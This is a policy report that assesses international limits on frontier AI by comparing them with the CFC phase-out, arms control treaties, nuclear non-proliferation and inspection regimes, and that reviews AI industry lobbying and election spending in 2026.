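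Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019 researchers used weather models to trace the air back and attributed an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already contacted Chinese foam makers, and several admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well.

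China inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The breach probably did little damage to the ozone layer because it ended quickly by the standards of atmospheric chemistry, although emissions did not fall until about six years after they began to rise.

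The Chinese government could end the illegal production without losing much, because foam makers had legal alternatives and the producers were small businesses with no strategic value. By contrast, a government might itself have ordered a secret AI project in its country.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, for now |
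| Substitutes | Yes, within a few years | Mostly no |
| Gain from acting alone | Large for the United States | Doubtful |
| Phased targets | Yes | Possible, but only if revised quickly |
| Trade ban on outsiders | Yes | Possible for chips, hard for models |
| Payments to reluctant countries | Yes | Useful for some, but not enough for China |
| Breaches that outsiders can detect | Yes, from the air | No equivalent trace |

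AI most resembles CFCs in its small number of producers. Frontier developers are few, and they depend on advanced chips that even fewer companies can make. But unlike a CFC factory, a model can be copied by anyone who obtains its weights. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so a limit on a few developers would also need to cover the release of weights.

The largest difference between limiting CFCs and limiting AI is the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator with another gas does the same job, but customers of frontier AI companies pay for capability, which a limit would restrict. Specialised systems can replace general ones for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but they would not give a company or an army the advantage of having the most capable general model. A way to build equally capable models that were reliably safe would be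 a true substitute, and a limit might encourage companies to look for one, as the CFC limits did.

AI targets could be phased in, but a freeze would be a harsher first step than it was for CFCs. Freezing CFCs at their 1986 level was mild because production was growing slowly. Training compute is growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a freeze at today's level would leave AI developers 76 percent below the trend after one year. Negotiators who wanted a gentle start would have to allow some growth, and they would need something like Montreal's majority rule to change the limit as they learned more.

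A trade ban could work for chips because the most advanced ones depend on a handful of suppliers in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. American export controls on China already rely on this concentration. But South Korea could regain the access it lost under Montreal's trade ban by joining the protocol, whereas China cannot end the chip controls by accepting a limit on AI. The controls therefore give China a reason to build its own chips but not to sign an agreement. A ban on trading models would be even harder to enforce because people can send weights across borders over the internet.

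A fund could offer poorer countries access to good models in exchange for staying within a limit, which would cost the leading countries little. China is in a different position than it was in 1990. It can pay for its own AI industry, and accepting a limit would mean giving up the chance to catch up with the United States. Payments could not easily make up for that.

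## When has arms control held?

Arms control has held when the parties wanted a limit and could check compliance without revealing much else. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, with each side's inspectors checking the other. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Some treaties that were easy to check still collapsed because a party stopped wanting them. Frontier AI is harder to control than most weapons because military and civilian AI look alike and both are spreading into almost everything.

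### Five treaties

| Treaty | Limit | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and press reports | Mostly held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No developing, making or keeping biological weapons | None | Still in force, despite a large secret Soviet programme |
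| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No chemical weapons; members destroy their stocks | Inspections by an international body | All declared stocks destroyed by 2023; Syria used such weapons after joining |
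| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The Washington treaty stopped a race to build battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted fixed ratios, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. The treaty had no inspections and hardly needed them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long.

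The rivalry moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number, so navies built many of them close to that size. A further treaty in 1930 capped the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets. Spies missed some cheating on tonnage, including by Japan, but the system ended because Japan's leaders had come to reject the smaller share they had accepted in 1922. They gave notice in 1934 that Japan would leave the treaty.

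The Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian research centres. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect drug companies' secrets.

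The INF Treaty needed inspections because its missiles travelled on trucks, which were hard to track by satellite. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Former officials criticised the Trump administration for not pursuing a Russian offer of inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001, and they might not have caught the new missile anyway, because inspectors could visit only sites the other side had declared.

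The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. Inspectors can reliably confirm that a state has destroyed the chemical agents it declared, but they may not find hidden stocks. They confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes in total. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later concluded that its government had used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

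### What has followed New START?

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, well before the treaty's limits ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits. The treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of its new types, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes, so Russia could build up in those areas without violating the treaty.

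When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia had no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

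Recent American, Russian and Chinese statements on nuclear arms do not limit any weapon. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*). Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that nuclear risks should be reduced, according to an article from Russian state media (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

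Experts disagree about how much has been lost. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) writes that verified treaties arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, objects that, to protect negotiations, the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this complaint, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of cheating. But it also supports Wolfsthal's point, because both sides destroyed missiles under the treaty and did not rebuild them.

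### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. All other members must do without them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

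This apparent success may only show that the treaty attracted countries that didn't want the bomb. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, or to get help with nuclear power, and then found a secret programme too risky. In the third kind, a new government regretted its predecessor's decision to join but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Outsiders can't reliably tell them apart, because every government wants to look like the first kind.

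Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to have joined the NPT in each year, given its other characteristics, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member.

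Earlier evidence was less clear. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Their own method depends on measuring how much each government wants the bomb, which governments conceal. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any statistical method can fully settle the question. Nuclear programmes are also few and secret, so reclassifying a handful can change a result. Kaplow adds in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that most studies assume countries seek the bomb for the same reasons today as in 1945.

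American pressure may also explain part of the effect. A scholarly discussion published by ISSF supports Nicholas Miller's argument that far more than nine countries would have nuclear weapons if the United States had not threatened sanctions. The two effects partly overlap, since the treaty's inspections help Washington decide whom to threaten.

The NPT probably did reduce the spread of nuclear weapons, because an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse Fuhrmann and Lupu's result. But the true effect is probably smaller than the sixfold difference they found. If governments already reluctant to build a bomb were more likely to join, and their data don't fully measure this reluctance, then part of the difference reflects restraint that would have happened without the treaty.

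### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that states could remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy attack. They therefore find fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, incomplete. For an agreement to hold, monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

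In their model, state A rewards state B for not arming. If B tries to arm in secret, the attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Success would gain B an amount *G*, but B loses the reward, worth up to *S*, if it is caught or if it succeeds and A sees its new weapons. Leaving out the lower value of later payoffs, B can be kept from cheating if:

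[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If *λ* = 0.2, *G* = 40, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10, the right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8*τ*, so A must detect at least 62.5 percent of failed attempts.

Now suppose inspections that detect more than 50 percent would also show A how to destroy B's forces. B would then refuse the inspections A needs, and no agreement would be possible. If satellites alone could detect 70 percent, the two states could still agree without B letting inspectors in. They could also agree if they redesigned the inspections to detect 70 percent without exposing B's other forces.

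In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, even if B could arm quickly and gain a decisive advantage. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never made a deal.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

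Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because inspectors would have discovered how low its own stocks were, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. The final treaty kept inspectors away from the most sensitive sites. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

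The theory is better at explaining why states make agreements than why agreements last. Other countries could monitor Japan's battleships about as well in 1934 as in 1922, but Japan's aims had changed. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers negotiated partly to protect their joint dominance of world politics. If he is right, their treaties depended on a shared interest that could fade no matter how good the inspections were.

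### Weapons that look like civilian goods

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on how the technology looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. A limit needs closer inspection when military and civilian uses look alike, and that inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

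Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Sorting these by whether states reached any agreement gives:

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 of 2, including long-range missiles after 1970 | 16 of 16, including warships and aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | 3 of 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | 1 of 5, the Biological Weapons Convention |

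Anti-satellite weapons belong in the bottom-right corner, called the "dead zone", because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on a ban, which began in 1978, failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was arguing that a full ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

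These counts overstate the pattern somewhat. Vaynman and Volpe classified each technology themselves, and the victors in a war imposed three of the 16 agreements in the top-right corner on defeated countries. Motor vehicles count as a failure in the dead zone, although there is little sign governments seriously tried to limit them.

A technology's place in the table can also change. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 after the United States called for extensive on-site inspections and the Soviet Union rejected them. By the time of the SALT talks in the 1970s, the United States had stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets themselves. Missiles had once used the same boosters and launch sites as space rockets, but by the early 1970s the missiles were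 in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger. Both changes probably helped, since satellites were still needed to photograph the silos.

### Where does AI fall?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone", where arms control is hardest. A military AI system's code may look much like a civilian system's, so an inspector might need to examine its inner workings. But armies and companies are building AI into so many other systems that an inspection could reveal far more than the agreement covers. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

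Their evidence for AI is indirect. They left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, so AI is not one of their 29 cases. Their conclusion also concerns military uses of AI, whereas the main danger that Amodei and others discuss comes from very capable general models, whoever uses them. A cap on the compute used to train any model would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart.

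Coe and Vaynman similarly suggest that governments between the world wars could have banned all motorised vehicles, which would have made secret armoured forces much easier to spot but harmed the civilian economy. A cap on training compute has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because it would leave existing models in use but deny everyone the benefits of better ones.

A general cap would not remove the risk of exposing secrets. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve banks, hospitals or an army, and an inspector with enough access to copy the model's weights could steal the most valuable thing there. If AI speeds up its own development, the gain from cheating (*G* in the model) could also be very large, so parties would demand close monitoring. Both the American and Chinese governments would have reason to fear this monitoring, though it would probably reveal more new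 information about China, which is the more closed society.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party to be impartial and to keep out spies, and Iraq's experience makes that trust harder to establish. Vaynman and Volpe prefer limits on what states do with AI to limits on what they possess. For instance, states could ban AI attacks on power grids and judge compliance by whether such attacks happen. But they would discover a violation only after the damage, so this approach is a poor safeguard against a model that escapes human control.

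### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

People often compare a limit on AI with nuclear arms control, because both involve a dangerous technology that depends on scarce equipment. The comparison works best for the hardware:

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips from a few suppliers |
| Where the work happens | Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Large data centres that use a lot of power |
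| Civilian demand | Mostly electricity | Almost every industry |
| Amount needed | Fixed by physics | Falls as methods improve |
| Copying the finished product | Needs more material | Takes a file transfer |

The fourth row shows a serious problem for any compute limit. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and that figure hardly changes. In 2024, researchers working with Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer could match today's best model with one-eighth of the compute. A fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it, and holding capabilities steady would require negotiators to keep lowering the cap.

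In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concludes that checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, if governments prepare early. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also borrow from nuclear strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material.

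Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity instead, in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that such general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly and slowly, and help countries with a strong industrial base the most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, arguing that these would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also warn that relying on a few developers would make society more fragile.

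These views conflict less than they seem, because they concern different stages. Baker's argument is strongest for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is strongest for models that others can already copy or cheaply reproduce. A limit could therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability more easily than stop it from spreading later.

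The commercial difference also affects whether governments would accept inspections. When West German officials discussed the NPT in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials feared for anything beyond the nuclear programme. Governments and companies would have broader worries about inspectors in the data centres that run much of the economy.

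The NPT is also the wrong nuclear treaty to compare with a limit on frontier AI, which would have to restrain the leaders themselves. The NPT mainly restrains countries that don't have the bomb and lets the five leading powers keep theirs. American and Soviet missile treaties are closer, but the two countries signed the first of them when their forces were roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to discuss arms control until it has caught up with the United States, and it has the same reason to refuse a freeze on AI.

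## How does industry lobbying shape agreements?

Companies have helped block some agreements, weakened others, and pushed for a limit when it suited them. The clearest estimate of lobbying's effect is that it lowered an American climate bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI. AI companies and their executives spent heavily on politics in 2026, but many of the candidates they backed in close races lost, and Congress has not passed the override of state AI laws that much of the industry wants.

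A company that dislikes a proposed limit can try to stop it or soften its wording. It can offer to regulate itself instead, as European carmakers did in 1998. It can also help write the technical standards that determine what a law requires in practice. Sometimes a company supports a limit because it expects to cope better than its rivals or can sell a replacement for the restricted product.

### Climate: blocking a treaty and a bill

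American manufacturers, oil companies and carmakers formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose binding limits on emissions. The coalition publicly cast doubt on climate science, although a Mobil scientist wrote in a 1995 draft for the group that the basic science "cannot be denied". In 1997 the coalition and its allies spent about $13 million on an advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. They argued that a treaty without limits for China and India would send American jobs abroad and do little for the climate.

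President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. In a note for a meeting with the coalition that year, the State Department suggested telling its members that he had done so "in part based on input from you". The note is unusually direct evidence of influence, though officials also write such notes to flatter their guests. In July 1997, before the main advertising campaign began, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. Some labour unions shared that objection, so the coalition probably strengthened opposition that would have existed anyway.

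Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure lobbying's effect in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Companies and other groups spent more than $700 million lobbying over climate policy while Congress was considering the bill.

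Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, so Meng and Rode inferred it from share prices. They tracked the bill's chances with a prediction market, where people bet on whether Congress would pass such a law. Suppose the chance rises from 40 to 50 percent and a company's shares fall by 1 percent relative to the market. Investors then seem to expect the company to be worth about 10 percent less if the bill passes than if it fails, or about $2 billion less for a company worth $20 billion.

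Meng and Rode found that companies with more to gain or lose from the bill spent more on lobbying, and that spending by the expected losers was more effective. They estimated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, an expected loss of about $60 billion in climate benefits.

The share prices and spending are observed, but the 13 points come from a model of how spending changes a bill's chances. A company that expected to lose from a bill may also have lobbied for an exemption rather than against the whole bill. Even so, the study estimates what would have happened without lobbying, which most accounts of lobbying don't do.

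### Ozone: why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. In 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance against further regulation, and soon afterwards stopped most of its research on substitutes. In September 1986 the alliance supported an international limit on the growth of production, a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel reported new ozone losses, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

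James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in replacing CFCs, a cheap commodity, with more expensive substitutes. An international limit also suited DuPont better than an American one, which would have let its foreign competitors keep making CFCs.

Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to regulation. DuPont knew of promising substitutes by 1980 but had no reason to develop them while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if the rules made them worth selling, and large-scale production of the main refrigerator substitute began only around 1990. This timeline supports Parson's account of when the products arrived. But Maxwell and Briscoe may still be right about why DuPont stopped resisting regulation, since a company can expect to profit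 from a product it hasn't finished developing.

### Weapons inspections: two industries, two answers

The main American chemical industry association spent years helping negotiators design the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members opened plants for trial inspections, and the negotiators added protections for trade secrets. The association then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The association estimated that the industry could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

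Unlike chemical companies, American drug companies opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, though their association would accept investigations of suspected violations. A chemical inspector can look for a short list of substances, but a sample from a drug plant might reveal a microbe that a company spent years developing. There was also no trade penalty for staying out of the biological treaty.

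When the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, its negotiator cited the risk to confidential business information. He also said that the draft would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence work. Some of that work was secret, so the government had its own reasons to keep inspectors away. The government repeated the drug companies' objection, but the record does not show that it would have accepted the protocol if they had not objected.

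Like the drug companies, AI companies have secrets that an inspector could copy. The chemical industry's example suggests that companies are more likely to cooperate if they design the inspections themselves and would lose customers by staying out of the agreement.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

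Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google, at about $6.5 million, and Microsoft, at about $5 million, spent about as much as in earlier years. In the first quarter, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), though they also lobby on many issues besides AI.

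These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was exaggerating, since Anthropic has supported several AI laws.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in this election cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two largest networks disagree about regulation:

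| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit |
| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
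| A loss in November | Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Rhett Marques, Alabama's 2nd District |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The side that spent more lost the race, so money alone can hardly have decided the result.

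After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. A week before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million backing Graham by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

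White also found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though most of that money came from crypto. These super PACs can still report high win rates because they also support candidates who are almost certain to win. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that Fairshake, the main crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future seems to have copied this strategy. It even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin.

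In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says that opposition to data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. A general swing to the Democrats would also explain many Republican losses, so the results are only weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

### Donations by executives

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that before the midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political spending, argues that earlier gifts to Donald Trump had already bought the industry influence over policy.

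The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but he had already campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order, and did so on his first day in office. The gift may have gained the Brockmans access, or rewarded a policy they already liked, but it doesn't explain why Trump favours light regulation.

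Donations can also backfire. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, and that Brockman withdrew $25 million of it after OpenAI employees objected. By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### California and Europe

The clearest case of an AI company getting a text changed is California's SB 1047, because the company's request, the change and the legislator's explanation are all public. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill in 2024, while Anthropic asked for amendments. In August its author, Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe occurred. He said the amendments addressed Anthropic's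 core concerns.

Governor Newsom's veto the next month is harder to attribute to industry lobbying. Companies had urged him to reject the bill, but so had prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, and his stated objection was that it ignored smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic endorsed.

OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act, and the final law does not treat them that way. In November 2023, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing legal duties for makers of general-purpose models with self-regulation through codes of conduct. The Act kept binding rules, but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models.

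In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The companies got much of what they asked for, but the EU also delayed the rules because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready.

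Companies also influence those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the main European committee writing them came from companies or consultancies. These members often know the technology best, but they can write a standard that their employers already meet.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Stan reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) that industry groups complained the EU's wider deregulation was too slow, and digital-rights groups that it went too far. The postponement left the duties on frontier models in place.

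### The campaign against state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Companies that support it say that fifty sets of rules would be costly and confusing. Critics object that without strong federal rules it would leave AI largely unregulated. The proposals have become less favourable to the industry over time:

| Date | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
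| May 2025 | House budget bill | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years; the Senate removed this by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Has the Justice Department challenge state laws and withholds some broadband funds |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Override certain state laws for three years |
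| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override state laws, but let Washington block unsafe models |
| November 2026 | Trahan's plan for the FRONTIER Act | Override only state laws weaker than the federal one |

*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the June draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft. Trahan's version would let California and New York keep any rules stricter than the federal ones, which is the opposite of what Leading the Future set out to achieve.

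Companies have had more success in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had already delayed it once.

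The White House accord could also reduce the pressure for a law. The companies signed it two weeks after news of the Senate draft, and Trump called it "a form of protection". If Congress now decides that voluntary audits are enough, the companies will have avoided a law that lets the government block their models. No public document shows that they signed to avoid such a law, and Congress can still pass one.

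### "China will win"

Opponents of AI rules often argue that restraint would give China the lead, much as the Global Climate Coalition argued that the Kyoto Protocol would send jobs to China. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and complained about the number of new rules in American states. He later softened this, saying China was just behind America.

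Companies use competition with China to argue for different policies. Nvidia wants permission to sell more chips there, arguing that Chinese developers should depend on American technology. Anthropic wants tighter controls on those chips. OpenAI argued in March 2025 that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones couldn't use copyrighted work. Each position suits the company that holds it, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

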